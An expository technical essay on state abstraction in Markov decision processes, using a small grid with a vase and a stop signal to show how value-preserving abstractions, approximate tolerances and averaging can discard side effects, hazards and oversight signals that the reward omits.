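# What Safety-Relevant Information Is Lost When Agents Plan over Abstracted States

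## What it means to plan over abstract states

In planning and in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from a numerical reward), state abstraction means treating many detailed situations as one, so that an agent can reason about a smaller world than the one it acts in. A robot that plans by its position on a floor map and ignores the furniture uses a state abstraction, as does a program that works on a sliding puzzle by tracking only half of the tiles. Theorists have worked out in some detail which groupings still let an agent do its task well. In nearly all of that theory, doing well means collecting as much as possible of the reward that the designer specified. An abstraction can therefore leave out anything that doesn't affect the reward, including things people may care about, such as whether the robot broke something on the way or whether a supervisor had told it to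 stop.

### The decision problem and a small grid

Most of this theory starts from the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts in discrete steps. It consists of a set of states, each a full description of the situation; a set of actions; a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; a reward function $R(s,a)$; and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action.

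A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

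An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state.

A robot on a grid of two rows and four columns makes this concrete.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | | | | |
| Lower row | start | | vase | goal |

The robot can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. It earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, which ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. A vase stands in the third cell of the lower row and breaks if the robot enters that cell. A supervisor has a stop signal, which is either on or off and does not affect how the robot moves. The reward does not depend on the vase or the signal.

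A ground state is a full description of this world, giving the robot's position, the condition of the vase and the setting of the signal. That makes 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The robot cannot be in the third lower cell while the vase is intact, which rules out two combinations, one for each signal setting, and leaves 30 possible ground states.

The direct route along the lower row takes three moves. The reward comes on the third, after two steps of discounting, so the route is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The detour through the upper row takes five moves and is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$. The optimal policy therefore drives through the vase. The planner still has all 30 ground states available, without any abstraction, so this behavior results from the reward alone.

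### Abstraction functions, fibers and weights

An abstraction function $\phi$ maps each ground state to an abstract state, the compressed description the agent plans with. The university lecture *AI Planning 11. Abstractions* (Torralba and Croitoru, 2018) describes this as "dropping some distinctions between states". The fiber of an abstract state $x$, written $\phi^{-1}(x)$, is the set of all ground states that $\phi$ maps to $x$. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses the term for the physical states that a robot's learned encoder maps to a single point, but it applies equally well to hand-made abstractions.

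If the abstraction keeps only the robot's position, the 30 ground states reduce to 8 abstract states. Seven of these each combine four ground states, since the vase can be intact or broken and the signal can be on or off. The eighth, in which the robot is in the vase's cell, combines only two because the vase is always broken when the robot is there.

To plan over these eight states the agent needs rewards and transitions for them. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, builds them with a weighting function $w$, which gives every ground state a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weights within each fiber add up to 1. In the notation used here, the abstract reward and the abstract transition function are

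$$R_\phi(x,a) = \sum_{s \in \phi^{-1}(x)} w(s)\, R(s,a),$$

$$T_\phi(x' \mid x,a) = \sum_{s \in \phi^{-1}(x)} w(s) \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(x')} T(s' \mid s,a).$$

The abstract reward is thus a weighted average of the rewards of the states in the fiber. The abstract transition probability is likewise a weighted average of each state's probability of landing anywhere in the destination fiber. One natural choice is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it, but any weights are allowed.

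In the grid, the choice of weights doesn't affect the average, because all members of a fiber earn the same rewards and move in the same way. The best plan over the eight abstract states is therefore worth 0.81, the same as the best plan over the 30 ground states. The abstraction is value-preserving, meaning that its best plan earns as much of the specified reward as the best plan over ground states. Several classes of abstraction come with a guarantee of this kind.

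The weights matter when the members of a fiber differ. Suppose the designer penalizes the robot 0.4 for every move it makes while the stop signal is on. For a robot at the start, with the signal on and staying on, the discounted penalties on the direct route total $0.4 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) \approx 1.08$. This exceeds the discounted reward of 0.81, so a planner over ground states keeps the robot where it is. A planner over positions, with equal weights on the members of each fiber, averages the penalty to 0.2 per move, whether or not the signal is on. The route's value is then about 0.27, so the robot drives off despite the signal.

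### Why agents compress at all

The most obvious reason to plan over abstract states is the size of the state space. Dearden and Boutilier note in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning* that it grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the problem, and many exact solution methods have to go through every state. One more yes-or-no fact about the grid would double the 32 combinations. For the 15-puzzle, the sliding puzzle on a four-by-four board, Torralba and Croitoru count sixteen possible positions for each of the fifteen tiles and the blank, which gives $16^{16}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, combinations, though many of these put two tiles in one place. An abstraction that tracks only the blank and seven of the tiles has $16^8$ combinations, a little over four billion.

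Learned models bring similar savings. In *LaLa-World* (2026), planning with a model that predicts compact image features was 2.9 times as fast as planning with a model that generates pixels in one refinement step per prediction, and 13.9 times as fast when the pixel-generating model took five steps.

Compression also helps agents learn. When the input is an image, much of it may be background that is irrelevant to the task, and Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) point out in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* that removing such detail lets an agent learn much faster. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of the children's game of hot and cold on an infinite grid, where the agent is told only whether its last move took it nearer to the goal. It can find the goal in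 near-optimal time, at any distance, by keeping track of the same eight directions of movement. Their analysis suggests that an agent needs a small, finite set of abstract states to carry what it learned over to larger tasks. If so, keeping every detail for safety would make an agent worse at larger tasks as well as increase computing time.

The designer or the learning algorithm must therefore choose what to discard. Abel gives the example of a hiker heading for a bridge. Shifting clouds and a passing bird don't count as changes of state because they have no bearing on reaching the bridge. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, writes that useful abstractions discard distinctions "whose effects are unimportant", and measures importance by the error in estimated value. Dearden and Boutilier's algorithm automatically deletes facts whose impact on value is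 negligible, after checking that they do not influence any fact it keeps. Applied to the grid, such a procedure would delete the vase and the signal because their impact on value is exactly zero.

Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the reward captures everything the designer wants. For the purposes of the thesis, Abel assumes what Richard Sutton and Michael Littman call the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. If the hypothesis holds and the designer wrote down the right signal, then nobody needs a fact with no effect on value to choose actions, and deleting it does no harm. The second condition is more likely to fail, as when the grid's designer presumably did not want the vase broken but left it out of the reward. Abel calls for a fuller philosophical treatment of the hypothesis and names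 safety among the properties that the thesis does not cover.

### A test for what survives

A distinction here is any function $f$ of the ground state, such as whether the vase is intact. It survives an abstraction exactly when $f$ is constant on every fiber, that is, when $\phi(s) = \phi(s')$ always implies $f(s) = f(s')$. The abstract state then determines $f$. If two states in the same fiber differ in $f$, no function of the abstract state can be right about both. For distinctions that concern an action in a state, the same condition must hold for each action separately. Mootz and colleagues prove the impossibility result for safety filters, programs that check each action a robot proposes and block the dangerous ones. If an action is safe in one state of a fiber and unsafe in another, a filter that reads only the abstract state and the action is wrong about at least one of them.

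Each test result applies to only one distinction under one abstraction. An abstraction that keeps only the robot's position passes the test for "the robot has reached the goal" but fails it for the vase and the signal.

Breaking the vase is a side effect, a change the agent causes that is not part of its goal. Both routes across the grid end in the same abstract state, the lower right cell. In the ground problem, they end in different states, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. A planner over positions can distinguish the routes by their length and the cells they pass through, but it cannot represent whether the vase is broken.

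A hazard is a state, or an action in a state, that leads to a failure someone wants to prevent. If that failure is a broken vase, then moving right from the second lower cell is a hazard in two of the four members of that cell's fiber and harmless in the other two, where the vase is already broken. A rule that depends only on position must forbid the move in all four or allow it in all four. Forbidding it protects the vase but also sends the robot on a needless detour when the vase is already broken, at a loss of about 0.154 in value.

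Whether the stop signal is on is an oversight-relevant distinction, meaning a difference between states that matters to the people supervising the agent. Each of the eight fibers contains states with the signal on and states with it off, so every policy over positions treats the two alike. Caution restricts the agent much more here than with the vase, because a policy over positions can avoid ever moving against the signal only by never moving.

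The three kinds overlap, since one person may count a broken vase as a side effect and another may count it as the outcome of a hazard. When a distinction survives, a penalty, a filter or a supervisor's instruction can refer to it, but the robot may still behave badly. Every distinction survives over the 30 ground states, and the robot still drives through the vase.

### What the observation lacks and what the abstraction drops

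So far, the robot could observe its whole ground state. Dearden and Boutilier also assume this, but call it unrealistic in many domains. A real robot receives an observation, such as a camera image, and compresses it, and information can be lost at either step. A robot without a camera gets no information about the vase's condition. One with a camera gets that information but discards it if it passes only its own position to the planner. The planner has the same eight abstract states in both cases.

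Information lost by the sensors and information lost by the encoder need different remedies. When the abstraction function is an observation map followed by an encoder, each of its fibers is a union of fibers of the observation map, as Mootz and colleagues show. The encoder can merge situations that the sensors separate, but it cannot separate situations that the sensors have merged. If one encoder drops the vase, a second encoder reading the same camera image can recover it, but a second encoder cannot help a robot that has no camera. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Latent Safety Filters* that a learned encoder fixes the fiber, and better sensing does not shrink it. A better camera therefore does not help if the encoder discards the vase.

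For the agent, the two losses are alike in one formal respect. Starre and colleagues treat planning over abstract states as a special case of acting under partial observation, with $\phi$ as the sensor. Agents with partial observations can often compensate by remembering what came before. A robot that recalls driving through the third lower cell can infer that the vase is broken, although its current cell does not show it. Mustakim and Lehnert accordingly define $\phi$ on whole histories of actions and observations, and the survival test still applies if histories replace ground states. Memory helps only when the history contains some information about the missing fact. In the grid, neither the vase nor the signal affects movement, so a complete record of cells and moves contains no information about the signal or about whether someone else broke the vase before the robot set out.

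## Which abstractions preserve value, and what each one merges

The grid robot lost no value by planning over position alone. Its best plan over eight abstract states earned 0.81, the same as its best plan over thirty ground states. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006), Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman worked out when this happens in general. They reviewed earlier abstraction schemes for Markov decision processes (MDPs) and defined five classes, each of which sets a condition that two ground states must meet to share an abstract state.

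### Five conditions for sharing an abstract state

The conditions are ordered from strictest to loosest, in essentially the form Abel gives them. Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are any two ground states with $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$, and a star marks the values and choices of an optimal policy.

1. Same model, $\phi_{model}$. For every action $a$ and every abstract state $x'$,
$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(x')} T(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(x')} T(s' \mid s_2,a).$$
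2. Same action values under every policy, $\phi_{Q^\pi}$. For every action $a$ and policy $\pi$, $Q^\pi(s_1,a) = Q^\pi(s_2,a)$.
3. Same optimal action values, $\phi_{Q^*}$. For every action $a$, $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$.
4. Same best action and same value, $\phi_{a^*}$. Some action $a^*$, the same for the whole fiber, satisfies $Q^*(s_1,a^*) = V^*(s_1) = V^*(s_2) = Q^*(s_2,a^*)$.
5. Same best action, $\phi_{\pi^*}$. Some optimal policy has $\pi^*(s_1) = \pi^*(s_2)$.

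The first condition compares the chances of landing in each *abstract* state. Two ground states can lead to different ground states and still meet it if the abstraction groups those successors together. Researchers usually call this condition bisimulation, and *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes it as "one of the strictest forms of state abstraction". Definitions vary a little, so *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) equates the same-model condition with bisimulation, whereas *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* treats bisimulation as the looser of the two. From here on, bisimulation means the first condition, as it does for Rosas.

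Li and colleagues proved that the classes are nested:

$$\Phi_{model} \succeq \Phi_{Q^\pi} \succeq \Phi_{Q^*} \succeq \Phi_{a^*} \succeq \Phi_{\pi^*},$$

where $\Phi_X \succeq \Phi_Y$ means that every abstraction in class $X$ also belongs to class $Y$. An abstraction that keeps every ground state separate belongs to all five.

The first link in this chain does not hold for every policy. Consider a policy that drives to the goal when the stop signal is off and stays put when it is on. Two states that differ only in the signal have the same model, but their action values under this policy differ. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) makes the general point that the model conditions preserve the optimal action values, but preserve the values of an arbitrary policy exactly only if that policy treats merged states alike. This section therefore applies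 the second condition only to such policies. Without this restriction, the condition would forbid most merging, because almost any difference between two states can make some policy act differently.

### Why four of the classes are safe to plan with

Li and colleagues also prove that an optimal plan in the abstract model is optimal in the ground problem for the first four classes, but can be suboptimal for the fifth.

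A short calculation covers all four positive cases. Each of the four conditions makes $V^*$ constant on every fiber, so let $V(x)$ be the common value in the fiber of $x$. If the planner uses $V$ to evaluate an action in its averaged model, it gets

$$R_\phi(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} T_\phi(x' \mid x,a)\,V(x') = \sum_{s \in \phi^{-1}(x)} w(s)\,Q^*(s,a).$$

The two sides agree because all the successor states in a fiber have the same value. No term $Q^*(s,a)$ on the right can exceed $V(x)$, and the shared best action makes every term equal to $V(x)$, so $V$ solves the abstract planning problem. If all the weights are positive, an action that is best in the abstract model is also best in every state in the fiber.

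The fifth condition allows states of different value to share a fiber, and then the calculation fails. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, call a variable policy-irrelevant if an agent can act optimally without it, and give a small problem where this isn't enough. Two binary variables, $X$ and $Y$, describe four states, and the agent can take a solid or a dashed arrow. From either state with $X=0$, the solid arrow gives a reward of 0 and leads to a rich state, where both arrows give 3 and end the task. The dashed arrow gives 1 and leads to a poor state, where the solid arrow gives 0 and the dashed one gives 1. Both the rich and the poor state have $X=1$.

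One optimal policy takes the solid arrow when $X=0$ and the dashed arrow when $X=1$. It earns 3 and doesn't depend on $Y$, so an abstraction that drops $Y$ can represent it. But dropping $Y$ also merges the rich state with the poor one. In the abstract model, both arrows from $X=0$ lead to the same state, and the dashed arrow has an immediate reward 1 higher. The planner therefore picks the dashed arrow, whatever the weights, and earns 2.

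This also explains why Abel can list a value loss of zero for the fifth class and still say that it does not always preserve the optimal policy. The zero refers to the best policy that the abstract states can express, but a planner working in the abstract model may not find that policy.

According to Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values from experience, converges to an optimal policy under the first three classes. Under the fourth, it may fail to converge unless the agent's behavior during learning stays fixed, though the action it ranks highest is still optimal. Under the fifth, it can settle on a suboptimal policy. If a grouping meets none of the conditions, the value of a weighted-average model can be arbitrarily smaller or larger than the true one, according to *Property-driven Causal Abstractions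 for Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

### The five classes on the grid

The upper row has cells U1 to U4, and the lower row has cells L1 to L4. The robot starts in L1, the vase is in L3, and the goal is L4. If the robot tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is.

The position-only abstraction meets the first condition. If the robot moves right from L2, it lands in L3 with a broken vase, whether or not the vase was already broken. If it moves up, it lands in U2 and the vase stays as it was. In both cases, the vase's initial condition affects neither the reward nor the next cell, and the abstract state records only the cell. The same holds for the signal, even if it switches on and off at random. Bisimulation, the strictest of the five, therefore permits an agent to merge an intact vase with a broken one and "stop" with "go".

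The looser classes permit everything that the stricter ones do, and some of them permit more.

| Condition | Fewest abstract states | What can share an abstract state |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 8 | All vase and signal settings within a cell |
| Same action values, every policy | 8 | The same |
| Same optimal action values | 8 | The same |
| Same best action and value | 6 | Also L1 with U2, and L2 with U3 |
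| Same best action | 3 | Also all six cells where moving right is optimal |

Going from eight abstract states to six loses no reward but removes the safe route. L2 and U3 are both two moves from the goal, and moving right is optimal in both, so they can share an abstract state under the fourth class. Moving right from L2 breaks the vase, while moving right from U3 leads harmlessly to U4.

Two five-move detours avoid the vase. In one, the robot goes up from L1 and later right from U2. In the other, it goes up from L2 and later right from U3. Each detour needs different actions in two cells that share an abstract state, and a deterministic rule must assign both cells the same action. No deterministic rule over the six abstract states takes the robot from the start to the goal with the vase intact. With eight abstract states, such a rule exists and earns 0.656. An abstraction can therefore preserve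 the best plan and still remove every acceptable alternative.

With three abstract states, the robot takes the same action in all six cells left of the last column, apart from the goal's own column. If the fiber's members have equal weight, the planner still chooses to move right and earns 0.81, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Why an unrewarded feature can always disappear

The vase and the signal are instances of a general fact. Take any decision problem with states $s$ and add a feature $z$ that affects neither the reward nor the way $s$ changes:

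$$R'((s,z),a) = R(s,a), \qquad T'((s',z') \mid (s,z),a) = T(s' \mid s,a)\; G(z' \mid s,z,a,s').$$

$G$ gives the probabilities with which the feature changes. These can be any probabilities, including ones that depend on what the agent does. Let $\phi(s,z) = s$, which drops the feature.

The rewards of $(s,z_1)$ and $(s,z_2)$ are equal by construction. The probability of reaching the fiber of $s'$ is the sum of $T'$ over all values of $z'$. Since $G$ sums to 1, that probability is $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for every $z$. Both parts of the first condition therefore hold. Because the classes are nested, the other four conditions hold too, and the value loss is zero.

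Suppose people assign a harm of size $K$ to some change in $z$, and the agent's best plan causes this change with probability $p$. The expected harm is $pK$. The abstract model does not include $K$, so the planner chooses the same plan whether $K$ is $1$ or $1{,}000{,}000$. If $p$ is above zero, the expected harm can be arbitrarily large even when the value loss is zero, so no bound on value loss can limit it.

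Walsh and colleagues include such a feature in an example. Their agent crosses a small grid and can also raise a counter, which incurs a penalty of 1 each time and affects nothing else. They applied the third, fourth and fifth conditions, and none of them kept the counter, which is what a designer wants for a counter. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* similarly describes a bisimulation that groups observations by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignores the wallpaper. The agent could, by the same argument, ignore a scratch it had just made in the wallpaper.

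The effect also appears in learned representations. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) tested a bisimulation method first with a reward that depended on two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and then with one that depended only on $x$. With the second reward, the learned representation became much less sensitive to $y$. The paper concludes that such representations suit a known reward and are less suitable when the later task is unknown or may change.

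Some of this harm would occur without any abstraction, because a planner over ground states with the same reward also drives through the vase. But the abstraction makes the behavior harder to correct. Suppose the stop signal is on in half of all episodes and never changes during an episode. A robot that can represent the signal can obey it every time and still earn 0.405 on average. A robot that follows a fixed rule over positions either sets out, earning 0.81 but disobeying in half of the episodes, or never sets out and earns nothing. Randomizing between these two rules gives a weighted average of their results.

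### What the conditions do keep

The classes allow states to be merged but don't require it. A designer can add the vase's condition to the abstract state, which raises the number of abstract states from 8 to 15, and the abstraction still meets all five conditions. The risk comes from methods that look for the smallest abstraction. A standard way to find the coarsest bisimulation is to start by grouping states that earn the same rewards, then split any group whose members lead to different groups. This procedure never separates states with an intact vase from states with a broken one, because the vase's condition affects neither the rewards nor the transitions between groups.

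If a harm eventually affects the reward, however indirectly, the splitting does separate states that differ in that harm. For example, if shards from the vase could puncture a tire and delay the robot ten moves later, the rewards at the end of that chain would differ, and the splitting would work backward from there until it separated states with a broken vase from states with an intact one. Under the exact conditions this happens however small the effect is, although approximate versions tolerate small differences.

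How much information survives depends on the class of abstraction. With a penalty of 0.4 for each move made while the signal is on, the first four classes must now keep the signal in every cell where the robot can still act, while the fifth must keep it only where it changes the best action. In L1, U1 and U2, the robot should stay put if the signal is on, because the penalties on the way to the goal exceed the discounted reward. In the other four cells, the robot is close enough to the goal that continuing is worth the penalties, so the fifth class can drop the signal there, even though a supervisor may care most about it during those last moves.

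The fourth class has a different gap, because it can drop variables that affect only the values of non-optimal actions. In Walsh and colleagues' example, the agent can also raise a "color" variable, with a penalty of 1 plus the current color for each step. Raising it never helps, so no optimal plan includes this action. The third condition keeps the color because the action's value depends on it, but the fourth drops it.

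If two states differ by a cliff instead of a color, a wrong step might carry a penalty of 1 in one state and 1,000 in the other. The fourth class still allows them to share an abstract state if the best action and its value are the same in both. The agent loses nothing as long as it follows its plan, but the difference in penalties matters when the action comes from elsewhere, such as random exploration during training or a person who takes over the controls. The third class is therefore considerably better for safety than the fourth, although both have zero value loss.

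### Merging actions as well as states

All five classes compare the same action in both states. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis supervised by Andrew Barto, drops this requirement. An MDP homomorphism consists of a map $f$ from ground states to abstract states and, for each state $s$, a map $g_s$ from its actions to abstract actions, such that

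$$R'(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a), \qquad T'(f(t) \mid f(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{t' :\, f(t') = f(t)} T(t' \mid s,a).$$

Moving east in one state can then count as the same abstract action as moving north in its mirror image. Ravindran proves that $Q^*(s,a) = Q^*(f(s), g_s(a))$ by induction on the number of remaining steps. With one step left, the values are equal because the rewards are equal. Each additional step adds equal rewards and equal chances of reaching states whose values are already known to be equal. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) shows that the values agree for all policies carried over from the abstract problem, not only the optimal ones.

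On the grid, a homomorphism can reduce the eight positions to five distances from the goal, with the abstract actions "closer", "farther" and "stay". L3, which holds the vase, and U4, which is harmless, are both one move from the goal, so they now share an abstract state. A robot that starts in U1 can reach the goal in four moves, either along the upper row or through the vase. Both routes are worth 0.729, and both are the same abstract plan, "closer" four times. The robot could therefore spare the vase without losing any reward. Whether it does depends on the rule that turns "closer" back into a direction, and the abstract problem gives no basis for choosing that rule.

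These conditions guarantee that an abstraction will preserve value, but an abstraction can violate them and still work. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) gives a small problem where the agent can carry out the abstract plans exactly, even though the grouping of states rules out a homomorphism.

### Keeping a safety cost as well as the reward

A designer who knows which harm to avoid can write it down as a cost $C(s,a)$ next to the reward. The usual formal setting is the constrained MDP, which *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as

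$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost and $d$ is the limit on cost.

An abstraction that preserves only the optimal action values of reward minus cost can merge states with different costs. Suppose the agent can go or stop, and either choice ends the task. Stopping has no reward and no cost. Going earns a reward of 1 at cost 0 in state $s_1$, and a reward of 1.5 at cost 0.5 in state $s_2$. Reward minus cost for going is 1 in both states, so the third condition allows them to share an abstract state. The first condition also allows this if the designer applies it to reward minus cost.

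If the agent starts in each state half the time and the cost limit is zero, the best policy over ground states goes in $s_1$, stops in $s_2$ and earns 0.5 on average. A policy over the merged state must stop in both and earns nothing. The merged model can also understate the cost. Averaging the two states equally gives going a cost of 0.25, which satisfies a limit of 0.3, but an agent that always starts in $s_2$ incurs 0.5. Whether the states can be merged also depends on the weight on cost, since doubling it makes going worth 1 in $s_1$ and 0.5 in $s_2$.

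Preserving the highest achievable reward and the lowest achievable cost as two separate numbers is not enough either, because the best policy under a cost limit is usually a compromise between them. Suppose there is no discounting, and in each of two states the agent can either quit for a reward of 0.5 at no cost or continue. In the first state, continuing leads to a choice between reward 1 at cost 1 and no reward at no cost. In the second, it leads to the same two options and a third, reward 0.9 at cost 0.1. The highest reward and the lowest cost after each action are the same in both states. But with a cost limit of 0.1, the agent should mostly quit in the first state and always continue in the second.

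Imposing the model condition on reward and cost separately is sufficient. Merged states must then have the same reward, the same cost and the same chances of reaching each abstract state. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that under exact model conditions, every policy over abstract states has the same value in the abstract model as in the ground problem. The theorem covers a general reward signal, so it applies to both reward and cost. The planner therefore predicts both totals correctly for every policy it considers.

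The best constrained policy is also among the policies over abstract states. For any policy over ground states, we can build a policy over abstract states that uses the actions in each fiber in the same proportions, with later uses discounted. Because all members of a fiber have the same chances of reaching every other fiber, the new policy visits each fiber as often as the old one. Reward and cost depend only on the fiber and the action, so both totals are unchanged.

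*Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives essentially this definition of a safety-aware bisimulation. According to the paper, reward, cost and transitions hardly ever match exactly in practice, so its driving system, FUSION, learns from a graded measure of similarity.

On the grid, this protection adds only six abstract states, raising the total from 8 to 14. Let the cost be 1 for the move that breaks the vase and 0 otherwise. Six of the cells then need two abstract states each, one for an intact vase and one for a broken one. The vase's cell needs only one because the vase is always broken when the agent is there, and the goal needs only one because no further cost can arise there. The abstraction still omits the stop signal because nobody defined a cost for it.

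Matching expected costs can also hide the risk of a rare disaster. An action that always costs 0.1 has the same expected cost as one that costs 10 once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise, so states that differ only in this respect can share an abstract state. A designer who cares about the rare case has to give it its own cost function, such as one that equals 1 whenever the original cost exceeds 5.

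## Approximate abstraction: error bounds, averaging and skipped steps

The exact conditions allow little merging in practice, because two states of a realistic problem rarely have exactly the same values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated random problems with 100 states and found no two states with equal optimal action values. They therefore let states share an abstract state if their values are close enough. For a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$,

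$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; |Q^*(s_1,a)-Q^*(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the third of the exact classes. A larger tolerance gives fewer abstract states but may cost reward.

### How much reward a tolerance can cost

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{max}$, and that the agent follows $\pi_\phi$, the best plan in the weighted-average model. Its loss from any state is then at most

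$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Abel and colleagues proved this for rewards scaled to a maximum of 1. Abel's thesis adds the factor $R_{max}$, which is correct if $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the largest reward. The argument has three steps, given here for $R_{max}=1$.

1. Let $D$ be the largest gap between an action's value in the abstract model and its true optimal value. The abstract value is an average, over the fiber, of the reward plus the discounted abstract value of the next state. Putting true values in place of the abstract ones changes it by at most $\gamma D$. What remains is an average of the members' true action values, which lies within $\varepsilon$ of each of them. So $D \le \varepsilon + \gamma D$, and $D \le \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
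2. The planner may overrate the action it picks by $D$ and underrate the best one by $D$. A single choice therefore costs at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if the agent acts optimally afterward.
3. The agent actually makes such a choice at every step. Adding up the discounted losses multiplies the cost by $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$.

The bound holds for any weighting function because the argument does not depend on the weights. Its usefulness depends heavily on the discount factor, as these figures for $R_{max}=1$ show.

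| Discount factor | Bound at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Maximum return | Bound is uninformative from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 10 | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
| 0.95 | 8 | 20 | $\varepsilon = 0.025$ |
| 0.99 | 200 | 100 | $\varepsilon = 0.005$ |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent can lose up to a fifth of the maximum return. At 0.99, the bound is twice the maximum return, so it rules nothing out. On the vase grid, the bound rules nothing out even at 0.9, because it allows a loss of 2 and the robot collects only a single reward of 1.

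Actual losses can be far smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues tested the condition on five small problems with a discount factor of 0.95. In Taxi, where the agent must deliver passengers, merging states lost no value while $\varepsilon$ was between 0.02 and 0.025, although the bound there is between 16 and 20. Beyond 0.025 the value dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to the task's reward structure, since the agent gets no reward once a merger hides something it needs to reach the goal.

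*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) bounds the value an agent can lose in one episode by treating each fiber as a single state, and proves that this bound is tight up to a constant factor. Some problems do produce losses of that order, so a better proof may not improve the bound much in general. The dependence on the discount factor is easier to avoid, since *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves a planning bound that also covers total and average reward. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) derives a computable upper bound for estimating the loss from a particular grouping, and uses estimated loss to decide which groups to split or merge.

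Comparing models instead of values gives a weaker guarantee, even though the exact model condition is the strictest of the five. If merged states may differ by up to $\varepsilon$ in reward and in their probability of reaching each abstract state, the bound on value loss in Abel's thesis, after a later improvement, is $2\varepsilon(1+\gamma(n-1))/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $n$ is the number of abstract states and $R_{max}=1$. With eight abstract states, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 14.6, which exceeds the maximum return of 10.

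### Harms that fit inside the tolerance

An abstraction with an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ can drop even harms that change the reward, if they are unlikely or far off. A disaster with a penalty of 10 and a probability of 0.001 changes an action's value by 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 1 that arrives 44 steps later changes it by about the same amount. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the abstraction may drop either one.

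Whether that matters depends on how well the penalty reflects the harm. In Minefield, another of the five test problems, most moves earn a reward of 0.2 and a move onto a mine earns nothing, so stepping on a mine reduces the agent's immediate reward by only 0.2. Abel and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.5 in one setting, which is enough to merge a state next to a mine with a state next to safe ground if the two are otherwise alike. They found that the agent kept nearly all of its value as the tolerance grew. But they measured only value and the number of abstract states, and an agent can do well on both measures while stepping on mines.

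The condition can also permit more than one grouping. If three states have action values of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, a tolerance of 0.01 allows the middle state to be grouped with either neighbor, but not both. Abel and colleagues built their groups greedily, so the result depended on the order in which they took the states, which they randomized across trials. Two runs with the same tolerance can therefore preserve different distinctions between states.

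### How averaging dilutes a rare harm

Larger harms can disappear when a designer or a learning algorithm groups states without a strict tolerance. Suppose a fiber contains 100 equally weighted states. An action gives a reward of 0.2 in each state, and doing nothing gives 0. In one state, the action also causes harm, which carries a penalty of 10. The average penalty across the fiber is $10/100 = 0.1$, so the planner values the action at $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. It therefore takes the action in all 100 states, including the one where the true value is $0.2 - 10 = -9.8$.

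The planner would refrain only if the penalty for the harm were more than 20. In a fiber of 1,000 states with one dangerous member, the penalty would have to be more than 200. A rare harm must therefore be worse to change the plan when the abstraction is coarser.

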